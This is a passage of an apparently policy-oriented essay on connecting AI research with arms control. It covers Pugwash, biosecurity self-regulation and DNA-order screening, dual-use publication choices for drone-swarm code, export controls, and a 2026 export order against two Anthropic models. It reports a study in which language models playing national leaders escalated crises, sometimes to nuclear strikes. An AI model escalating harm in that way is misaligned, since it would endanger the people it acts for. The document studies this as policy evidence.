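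A related worry is that contact between the two fields makes military work seem normal. An engineer who attends enough workshops on responsible military AI may stop asking whether to do such work and ask only how. This is plausible but hard to test. However, OpenAI, Google and Meta all relaxed their rules on military use while the two fields had little contact, so keeping them apart did not prevent the changes. Competition, contracts and the war in Ukraine explain the changes well enough.

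### Scientists as arms controllers

The Pugwash conferences are the usual precedent for scientists who engage with arms control without endorsing weapons. They began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, two years after Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent intellectuals had called on scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Participants attended as private individuals and talked behind closed doors. Joseph Rotblat, one of the founders, had left the American atomic bomb project on grounds of conscience but spent decades talking with people who advised weapons programmes.

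The Pugwash meetings could produce technical ideas that diplomats lacked. In 1962, when governments were arguing over inspections for a ban on nuclear tests, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations that would detect underground explosions. The idea was useful, but the 1963 treaty avoided the issue by leaving underground tests legal. Many historians nevertheless give Pugwash some credit for that treaty and for the 1972 limits on missile defences. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

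Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite Pugwash as an example for AI researchers. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and presented the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. They argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, but that its present methods cannot cope with advanced AI, so AI researchers must take a leading role in developing new ones. Their evidence includes an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are several generations old, but diplomats would still need AI researchers to tell them whether newer ones behave better.

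Fujimoto and Benz concede that arms control can expose a country's weaknesses, and that some critics think it makes war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. They also accept that checking compliance may be harder for AI than for biology, where governments have failed to agree on inspections. They respond that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, which is true but does not make an agreement feasible.

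The paper also shows why military AI cannot be handled entirely apart from civilian AI. Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring computing power only in military AI, to spare civilian developers. But elsewhere they say that military and civilian applications are technically hard to tell apart, so any such monitoring would need the cooperation of civilian companies.

AI researchers are also in a weaker position than the physicists of 1957, many of whom had built the bomb and whose governments had to listen to them. Today much of the relevant knowledge belongs to competing companies, whose employees may not be free to discuss it. Pugwash-style meetings are nevertheless starting again. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an April 2026 meeting in California where more than 100 experts from universities, governments, national laboratories and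 the AI industry discussed nuclear and biological dangers.

### Which premises survive

The second premise, that governments need developers' help, holds almost without qualification. The other three hold only if most governments condemn the harms concerned, weapons specialists tell developers what to look for, and the law requires the more expensive precautions. These conditions support a narrower connection than the one envisaged in the 2020 report, which included the hope that voluntary care would also restrain armies' own use of AI. The companies' record on military use since 2024 is discouraging, and an American court has ruled, for now, that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier that insists on its own limits.

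## Codes of conduct, education and publication review: the example of the life sciences

The least demanding way to connect the two fields is for scientists to address security concerns themselves. They can write codes of conduct, teach students about misuse and consider the risk of it before they publish. None of this needs a treaty, and most of it costs little. Biologists have been trying these measures for fifty years, so there is a record to judge them by.

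### From Asilomar to the Fink report

In July 1974 eleven molecular biologists in the United States, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end it. They agreed that the most dangerous experiments should wait, but that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated danger, for instance by using bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory.

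The agreement was voluntary until June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned it into guidelines and made following them a condition of its grants. NIH began relaxing the guidelines a few years later, as the work turned out to be safer than Berg and his colleagues had feared. Nobody has linked an outbreak of disease to these experiments, but this is weak evidence that the guidelines worked if the danger was small from the start.

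AI researchers admire the 1975 Asilomar meeting, and in 2017 some of them met at the same place to draw up their own principles. The 1975 meeting was about accidents, and its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, although the Biological Weapons Convention came into force the following month. In the same years the Soviet Union, which had joined the convention, was building up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that applied the new techniques to weapons, and the scientists at Asilomar had no influence on that work.

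American biologists turned their attention to the deliberate misuse of biology after someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001, killing five people. They were also alarmed when Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated animals, and when a team in New York State announced in 2002 that it had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. A committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, responded with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). The Fink report named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they begin, including any that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen to spread. It left most of the work to scientists, with university biosafety committees examining proposals, journals deciding what was too dangerous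 to print, and professional societies teaching their members about misuse.

The report was not binding. The US government accepted its proposal for a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but the board could only advise. A federal policy on such experiments did not follow until March 2012, and it covered government-funded work on fifteen pathogens and toxins. In seminars shortly after the report came out, Dando and Rappert found that few life scientists had thought about misuse, so the report had evidently not reached many laboratories by then. The board's advice did have one lasting effect. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* traces the first American guidance on checking DNA orders to a 2006 report by the board.

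### The dispute over bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. NIH had paid for both projects, which were meant to show whether the virus could cause a pandemic.

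That December, the advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work, the first time it had made such a request. The journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. It did not, partly because of its own laws on export controls and freedom of information. Flu researchers meanwhile announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing everything. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full within three months.

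The board objected only after the viruses had been made and several people had seen drafts of the papers, so it could prevent little. It wanted a compromise in which only approved readers would get the full details, but this failed because no institution existed to approve them. A research group that wants to share risky AI code with trusted colleagues today faces much the same problem.

The American government has since moved its controls from publication towards funding, where it has more power. It suspended funding for some such experiments from 2014 to 2017, and in summer 2026 it issued a new policy on dangerous pathogens. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu, the policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that may make a pathogen spread more easily. It also continues the suspension of 40 projects halted in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis,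 which spreads slowly and can be treated. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation think the vague wording could make the rules harder to follow.

### Codes of conduct and preprint screening

Codes of conduct gained favour among diplomats after the attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. They were one of the few subjects that the convention's members could still discuss, and a meeting in 2005 dealt with them at length. The best-known result is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, which Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, published in 2021. People from some twenty countries helped write the guidelines.

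The guidelines contain ten principles that universities and academies can adapt for their own codes. They ask scientists to learn about the relevant laws, consider possible misuse at each stage of a project and weigh the risks of sharing results. Nobody enforces the guidelines, and member states did not even agree to endorse them at the convention's 2022 review conference. Whether they have changed anyone's behaviour is unknown and would be hard to find out, because a scientist who quietly drops a dangerous experiment leaves no record of the decision. Still, Chinese and American institutions agreed on a text about biological weapons when their governments agreed on little, and they might not have managed it if the text had been binding.

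Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before journal review, can do more than a code of conduct because they can refuse a paper. Righetti and Boulanin cite bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main servers for biology and medicine, which screen submissions for biosecurity and health risks. The servers have published little about what they reject on security grounds, so the effect of this screening is again unclear. Authors can also post a rejected paper elsewhere.

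Journals have the same weakness. In 2016 a team at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. *Science* rejected the paper, citing among other things the administrative burden of a dual-use review. *PLOS ONE* had its own committee examine the paper, concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks and published it in 2018. The editors of both journals acted responsibly by their own standards, but the rejection by *Science* did not prevent the information from being published.

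### Screening of DNA orders

Screening of DNA orders also began as self-regulation, but it has moved furthest towards law. Customers send a company the DNA sequence they want as a string of letters, and the company makes the molecules and posts them back. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is.

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, date the first steps towards US screening policy to the synthetic poliovirus of 2002. In the mid-2000s private groups wrote screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. In 2006 somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order properly. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts this among the episodes that exposed gaps in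 screening. In 2010 the US health department issued voluntary screening guidance, the first from any government.

Several of the largest suppliers of synthetic DNA had formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and worked out how to screen orders. As *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* explains, members compare orders with a shared database of regulated pathogens and supply genes from those pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories. But a supplier could avoid the expense of screening by staying outside the consortium. According to *Safety by design*, published in early 2023, no government yet required screening.

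Voluntary screening caught less than its supporters hoped. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two colleagues reported that, in a test approved by the FBI, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Screening software has also lacked a common standard. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) compared screening tools and found that when they disagreed, usually one tool differed from the rest. The tools disagreed because they used different algorithms and different definitions of a sequence of concern.

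In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal money for the life sciences, so that grant holders had to buy from suppliers that screened. A year later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace these rules, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department, records. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, sets out its main requirements:

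- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- Suppliers also have to check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and store their records for eight years or more.
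- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The older rules relied largely on suppliers' own assurances, but NIST will now test suppliers by trying to get past their screening. A researcher who breaks the new rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The requirements take effect in stages until October 2027.

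The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, so a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes experts on further gaps. Esvelt points out that someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, since manufacturers need not buy them back. She also notes that a person can make a dangerous pathogen by altering existing DNA. NIST has no assured budget for its part of the work. Even so, Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

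Closing the main gap would take an act of Congress. In June 2026 the heads of the major AI companies, some of their sharpest critics and many life scientists signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening and record-keeping, which GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, described as a rare point of consensus. Large American DNA suppliers also want such a law, since it would bind their cheaper competitors. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. If Congress does not pass them before its session ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening. Hopkins suggests that American requirements may spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

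It took 24 years to get this far, even though DNA is unusually well suited to control. It is a physical good from a limited number of suppliers, each of which sees the order before filling it, but software needs no supplier once a copy is public. In AI, only companies that run models on their own computers are in a similar position, so for most academic code the decision still rests with the people who write it.

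### Teaching AI students about misuse

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and SIPRI ran an EU-funded programme from 2023 to 2025 to reach those people early in their careers. UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security* explains that the programme was set up because people in civilian AI were too often unaware that misuse of their work could threaten peace, and unsure what they could do about it.

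Two-day workshops for master's and doctoral students were its most distinctive part. UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) records that the first, in Malmö in November 2023, had 24 participants from 17 countries. The workshops in Tallinn in February 2024 and Lisbon that June had 18 participants each, and others followed in Brussels and New York. The Tallinn group included students from China, India, Iran and Singapore. The organisers paid for travel and chose applicants for their motivation and for a mix of countries, disciplines and career plans. Applicants needed no prior knowledge of ethics or security.

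The students learned about responsible AI, how others might misuse civilian systems, and the international rules that apply. They then assessed risks themselves in exercises borrowed from computer security, in which a "red team" looks for ways to use a civilian project to cause harm and a "blue team" tries to prevent it without spoiling the project. Many doctoral students told Boulanin and colleagues that it takes a good deal of imagination to see how their own theoretical work could do damage. The exercises help with this by making it the students' explicit task to imagine an attack.

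The programme also held four round tables with professors and six with companies, as well as seven dialogues that brought different groups together. One public event in 2024 was about what the AI field could learn from the biotechnology industry. In July 2025 Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer published the handbook that came out of this work. It collects basic knowledge and methods for judging and reducing the risk of misuse during research. Lecturers can use material from it in their courses, and students can read it on their own.

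The first three workshops reached 60 students. If the other two were of similar size, the total was about a hundred, while the largest AI conferences draw well over ten thousand people. Direct teaching on this scale can't change a profession. The handbook and the round tables for professors could, in principle, since a lecturer who gives one session a year to 200 students reaches more people than all the workshops did. But the programme seems to have been strongest where interest already existed. Boulanin and colleagues name four universities as exceptions that have tried to bring responsible innovation into their teaching. Three of them, New York University, Umeå and Tallinn University of Technology, helped to run workshops.

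UNODA's accounts cover how many people came, where they came from and what they did there, but include no figures on what participants learned, how many courses have adopted the handbook, or whether anyone later changed a project. Because the organisers chose among applicants, they could have run a modest study by asking both accepted and rejected applicants a year later whether they had consulted a review board or withheld any code.

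A two-day workshop may not be enough. Günzel, an engineer, finished his master's degree without a compulsory ethics course, and writes that he and his classmates treated ethics as a hobby. He cites the sociologist Erin Cech, who found that American engineering students' concern for public welfare fell during their education. If several years of training reduce that concern, one workshop is unlikely to restore it. Günzel would prefer compulsory ethics seminars at every level, taught by engineers.

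### A drone swarm and five ways to publish it

Boulanin and colleagues use code for controlling a drone swarm as an example of academic work that people could easily misuse. Suppose a university group has written software that lets thirty small drones search a forest for landslide survivors. The drones divide the ground among themselves without satellite positioning or a central controller, and if some crash, the others take over their share. If the drones searched for targets instead of survivors, much of the same software could help coordinate an attack, even after defenders had shot down part of the swarm.

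The group has to publish something, because two of its members need the paper for their doctorates.

| Choice | What other researchers can reproduce | What somebody planning misuse obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The simulations and the flights | Working software, permanently |
| Omitted details | The reasoning, and the results with much extra work | A description to rebuild from |
| Reduced function | The simulations, or flights with a few drones | Part of the software |
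| Vetted access | Everything, if the group approves them | Little, unless an approved user passes it on |
| No release | Nothing | Nothing from this group |

Full release is best for science because other groups can check the claim that thirty drones find survivors twice as fast as ten, correct mistakes and adapt the software for fires or floods. But full release is also the only choice the group can't take back, because deleting the code a month later would not remove the copies.

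The drug-discovery researchers omitted details when they published their warning about toxic molecules. The swarm group might likewise explain its method and prove that it works in principle, but leave out the code and the settings it found through months of test flights. Reviewers would then have to take the flight results largely on trust. A state laboratory could fill the gaps, so omission mostly hinders amateurs. It hinders them less than it did a few years ago, because AI coding agents can write much of the missing software from a good description.

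Whether reducing the program's function works depends on how the group does it. A line in the code that limits the program to five drones would not be enough, because anyone could change the number. The group would have to remove the part that reassigns the work of lost drones, or release only the simulator. Rescue services would then get a less useful tool, and other researchers could not test the program's most original part.

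Vetted access preserves nearly all the scientific value for those who obtain it. But someone has to read the requests, confirm identities and keep a list, probably for years after the doctoral students have left. They must also decide whether a laboratory in Iran or a start-up with a defence customer counts as a legitimate user, and may need an export licence before sending the code abroad. Researchers at little-known universities are likely to wait longest, and would lose some of the benefits that open software has given them.

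Withholding all of a project's research does least to prevent misuse when similar work is already public. In 2022 a team at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest without satellite positioning and put its code online. Anyone who wants to build a swarm can start from that code. The group should therefore compare each part of its own software with what is already available. In this case, the new part is the drones' ability to recover from losses.

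A sensible decision would be to publish the paper and the simulator, and to give the recovery code and flight settings only to vetted users. If the university won't pay for vetting, the group could leave those parts out and say so in the paper, so that reviewers know what they cannot check. Colleagues could act as a red team before the decision or, better still, when the group applies for its grant and can still design the recovery code as a separate part.

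Many large universities have a review board that could advise on these issues, but researchers normally have to approach it themselves. Boulanin and colleagues heard that researchers, especially junior ones, often fail to do so, sometimes even when they have a duty to.

### Proposals for robotics and the careful author's problem

Righetti and Boulanin want the whole field of robotics to face such decisions, not only the occasional conscientious group. They consider open robotics research more likely to lead to harm than nuclear or biological research, because building a robotic weapon at home takes far less money and skill. It is plausible that robotics would lead to more incidents, although a single biological attack could kill many more people.

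Their proposals cover education, incentives, moderation and red lines. They want core robotics courses to include dual use and cybersecurity. As incentives, funders would require a risk assessment with each application, journals and conferences would include one in peer review, and professional societies would supply checklists and give awards for good practice. Moderation would involve screening risky work before publication and, for some code, asking users to identify themselves and state their purpose. The Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, could define levels of risk and keep a record of real misuse to inform later decisions. Red lines are uses that the field agrees to rule out. Authors could write them into their licences, then cut off, sue or blacklist anyone who crossed them.

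A licence may restrain a company that cares about its reputation and can be sued, but it will not restrain a militia. Screening publications depends on every important outlet taking part, as the horsepox paper shows.

Career incentives are the larger obstacle. A young researcher needs papers, citations and, increasingly, software that others use. Suppose the swarm group spends three months on a risk assessment and then withholds part of its code. A rival group that releases everything immediately may publish first and get the citations, and its software may become the standard tool. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that promotion committees give no credit for such care and that the pressure to publish discourages it. More education could even make this worse for a student who takes it seriously, because she would see a risk that her competitors ignore.

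Prizes would help a few people, but a rule that applies to everyone would remove more of the disadvantage, because rivals would have to do the same work. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried a mild version in 2020, when it required authors to discuss the wider effects of their research, including harmful ones. Many of the statements were vague, and a year later the organisers replaced the requirement with a checklist. A few paragraphs added to a finished paper seldom change the research. A funder can ask about wider effects before the work starts and can refuse to pay, as American agencies now do with DNA orders. Funders have no such power over companies that pay for their own research, which includes much of the most advanced work in AI.

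## Export controls and compliance programmes

Export controls are the part of non-proliferation law that civilian developers already have to obey. They apply even to companies that pay for their own research, and violations can lead to large fines or prison. Most control lists come from the supplier groups described earlier, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and each government applies them through its own law. In the United States that law is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, and in the EU it is the 2021 dual-use regulation, which national authorities apply.

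### How a licence requirement arises

An exporter first checks its product against a control list. The American and EU lists describe items by technical features, such as the accuracy of a gyroscope or the sensitivity of a thermal camera. A product that matches an entry needs a licence for some destinations but not others. Officials consider the item, the buyer and the declared use. They approve most applications, but they can refuse a sale or attach conditions to it.

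A product that is not on the list may still need a licence under a catch-all clause, depending on how the buyer will use it. The EU's main catch-all covers unlisted items if the exporter knows, or the authorities have warned it, that they are meant for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. A clause added in 2021 covers surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression. American law has similar clauses, along with a list of named foreign buyers. BIS can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of sale. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before announcing a public rule.

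Emailing a design file to a colleague abroad can be an export, and so can putting it on a server that the colleague can access. Under the US "deemed export" rule, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California is treated as having exported it to that employee's home country. The EU has no such general rule, although its controls on technical assistance can cover advice to a visitor who lives outside the EU.

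Published information and basic research are mostly exempt from export controls, but American and EU law define research differently. American law exempts research that scientists intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions on publishing. EU law exempts work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim", which is a narrower test. A university project on drone swarms for landslide rescue could easily qualify for the American exemption but not the EU one. In 2012 the Dutch government made Ron Fouchier get an export licence before sending his bird-flu paper to *Science*. A court agreed with the government in 2013, but an appeal court later set the ruling aside without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

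Compliance officers often judge how basic a project's research is by its technology readiness level, a scale from 1 (a principle on paper) to 9 (a system in regular use). In a UN essay on AI misuse, Brockmann says they combine this with a technical assessment of possible prohibited uses. The scale suits hardware better than AI, because a doctoral student's AI experiment can become a working tool as soon as someone downloads it.

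### Chips, weights, code and advice

The American chip controls of October 2022 set limits on performance. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just below them, and BIS rewrote the limits a year later. The US has since loosened parts of the policy. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. The EU added quantum computers, some advanced computing chips and more chip-making equipment to its common list in 2025.

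Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, briefly had their own entry on the US export control list. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule created the entry in January 2025 for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, companies could not send such weights to China, Russia or other embargoed countries. In most of the rest of the world, only companies based in a small group of trusted countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. Open-weight models were exempt. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said stifled innovation.

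Export controls cover code that matches a list entry or serves a forbidden use, unless the code is already public. The entries can be very narrow. In January 2020, BIS placed a temporary control on software for training neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images, but only if the software had a graphical interface and several other listed features. Similar software with only a command-line interface was apparently not covered.

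Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet receives neither the model's weights nor its code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that export controls have not traditionally applied to this kind of service. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology.

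| Item | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Listed by performance; licence needed for China and some other destinations | Some advanced chips listed |
| Weights of a closed model | No general entry; catch-alls and letters may apply | No general entry; catch-alls may apply |
| Published weights and code | Largely exempt | Largely exempt |
| Unpublished code | Licence needed if it matches an entry or serves a forbidden use | Same |
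| Use of a model over the internet | Traditionally exempt; disputed since June 2026 | No settled common view |
| Advice to a customer | Licence needed if it conveys listed technology or supports certain weapons uses | Licence needed if it concerns listed items and serves a catch-all use; member states may go further |

Most civilian AI is not on export control lists, and whether a sale needs a licence usually depends on the buyer and the use. A company has to find out both for itself.

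### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Governments have already tried to control exports of a kind of software that both attackers and defenders need. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts that it emerged during the Arab Spring that Western companies had sold repressive governments tools for spying on dissidents. In response, Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar members to add "intrusion software" to the control list in 2013. The drafters told Just Security, an American law and policy journal, that they meant to control commercial products such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police agencies.

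The members defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program carry out somebody else's instructions. They controlled the systems that operate and deliver intrusion software, the technology behind those systems, and the technology for developing intrusion software. They left the software itself uncontrolled because they knew that security researchers exchange such code every day.

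The last of these caused much of the trouble. To show that a flaw is real, researchers write a small program that exploits it, and a description of how that program works could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Security companies added that many protective products also hook into a system and alter its code, so the definition covered them too. Katie Moussouris, who helped develop bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws, told the Internet Governance Project that the definition included "the fundamental components of all vulnerability research".

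BIS made matters worse in May 2015 with a draft American rule that went further than the Wassenaar text. It would have required licences for ordinary products that companies use to test their own defences, and it had no exception for research. According to SC Media, a security news site, an American who found a flaw in a foreign company's program would have needed a licence before telling the company. The researcher would also have needed one to discuss the flaw with a foreign colleague, even one sitting beside them.

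After a flood of hostile comments, BIS withdrew the draft. The US delegation then took technical experts, Moussouris among them, to the Wassenaar talks. It failed to persuade the other 40 members in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. Hinck lists the changes:

- The control on software now covers only products specially designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything that operates or communicates with it.
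- Software that installs updates authorised by a system's owner is exempt.
- The technology controls no longer apply to disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents.
- Governments may still check whether people who use the new exemptions qualify for them.

The White House's cybersecurity coordinator, Rob Joyce, praised the result in CyberScoop, but it took almost four more years to reach American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) adopted the controls and created an exception that lets companies export the listed items to most destinations without a licence. The rule took effect in January 2022, more than eight years after the original listing.

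It is unclear how much the controls hindered the companies they were meant for. VUPEN, a French firm that sold exploits, believed the controls applied to it and said it would exclude customers in some countries, but it was also widely thought to be considering a move to a country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Reports of European surveillance tools reaching Middle Eastern dictators continued after the EU listed intrusion software in 2015. Listing only requires the seller to apply for an export licence, which a government can grant if it favours the customer.

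The 2017 changes are a better model for AI than the 2013 text, because they exempt activities that defenders need instead of trying to tell good code from bad. People who test AI models face a similar problem. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules against the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. This could happen when a company tests whether its model gives out controlled knowledge about pathogens, because the test answers may be controlled too, and a foreign specialist may need a licence to read them.

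### Joining compliance programmes to ethics boards

Larger exporters have an internal compliance programme, which consists of the staff, rules and checks an organisation uses to comply with export-control law. The European Commission published guidance for companies in 2019 and for research organisations in 2021. The guidance recommends a commitment from top management, clear responsibilities, training, screening of each transaction, audits, record-keeping and secure storage. Consultancies now sell help with these programmes, and KPMG's *Internal compliance programmes for foreign trade controls* (2024) promises clients confidence without needless delays to their foreign trade.

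Companies and universities may also have an ethics board, but it is often not connected to the compliance office. University boards typically check whether studies treat human subjects properly. Company boards vary widely in membership and powers. Brockmann proposes that the board and the compliance office set up procedures to communicate, notify each other of difficult cases and align their policies. He calls putting them in touch an easy first step.

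He thinks compliance officers and ethics boards each have something the other lacks. Compliance officers know how to investigate a customer, recognise warning signs and restrict access to sensitive files. Some have also assessed whether a buyer might use a product to violate human rights. Ethics boards can object to a sale that the law allows, which matters because governments tend to refuse a licence only when the risk of serious violations is clear or overriding, and because much AI needs no licence. His main example is facial recognition. The US Commerce Department proposed new controls on some of these systems in 2024, but by then a company that waited for the government to act would have been selling them freely for years.

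The evidence that joint review works is limited. Brockmann cites compliance professionals' experience, which he calls anecdotal, and nobody seems to have compared companies that link the two offices with companies that do not. However, the proposal requires few resources, and it is easy to see how joint review would work in a particular case.

### An order for object-tracking software

A hypothetical start-up in Ghent makes software that keeps a television camera on one cyclist in a crowded race. A drone maker outside the EU wants to buy the software and two months of help adapting it. The customer says it films sport and inspects pipelines. It asks for a version that works with a thermal camera, follows vehicles, and keeps tracking its target during a steep dive after the radio link has failed.

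| | Compliance officer | Ethics board |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks | Is the software listed? Is the destination under embargo? Who is the buyer, and what use has it declared? | Whom could the product hurt? Could the customer adapt it? Would we defend this sale in public? |
| What it examines | The order, company registers and the buyer's signed statement of use | The technical request and the engineers' explanation of it |
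| What it notices | The buyer shares a director with a trading firm that ships to an embargoed country | Nobody inspects a pipeline by diving at a moving lorry |
| What it decides alone | No list entry, no embargo on the buyer's country, so no licence needed | Worrying, but the lawyers have cleared it |

The officer's clue is weak by itself, because many honest companies share a director with a dubious one. The board's clue is stronger but points only to a weapon, which the buyer's own army may lawfully buy. Together, they suggest that an attack drone may be going to a country under embargo, a use covered by the EU catch-all. An exporter who knows of such a use must notify the national authority, which decides whether the sale needs a licence. The two clues may not amount to knowledge, but some member states require a licence on suspicion alone, and any exporter can ask the authority before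 shipping.

The EU's rules on technical assistance concern listed items, so the support contract's two months of advice about unlisted software might not be controlled unless Belgium's own rules go further. But any modified code that the engineers send is itself an export, and a compliance officer who saw only the original order might overlook it.

Without the trading firm, the two offices together would find no legal obstacle. The drone maker would just be a likely supplier to its own country's forces, and the start-up would have to decide whether it wanted such customers. A joint review can't settle that question, but it does ensure that the company decides it deliberately.

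Few start-ups have either office. One founder could work through both columns of the table with an outside adviser before signing a contract, and that would catch most of the problems two offices would. It would help to decide in advance that an unanswered question in either column delays the sale, because a founder who needs the money would find it hard to set that rule when a deal is ready to sign.

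### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a US export control order led Anthropic to switch off two AI models worldwide. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small number of partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June a letter from the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it switched the models off for everyone within hours. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

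#### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, and Bloomberg published its text on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited, neither of which is the clause about weapons of mass destruction that early commentators had guessed. The first concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Neither fits the order well. The order applied to Canadians as much as to Russians, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence use it meant.

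It is harder to say whether a chat with a model is an export at all. The deemed-export rule covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. A user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers, but not its weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers to millions of questions, a method known as distillation. But the rule does not cover compiled programs, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from one. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not make every answer a release.

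Rozenshtein takes a more favourable view of the government's authority. Export law defines technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, which arguably includes a model's answer that explains how to build a cyberweapon. That argument might support blocking particular answers, but to justify blocking the whole model, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

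#### The stated reason

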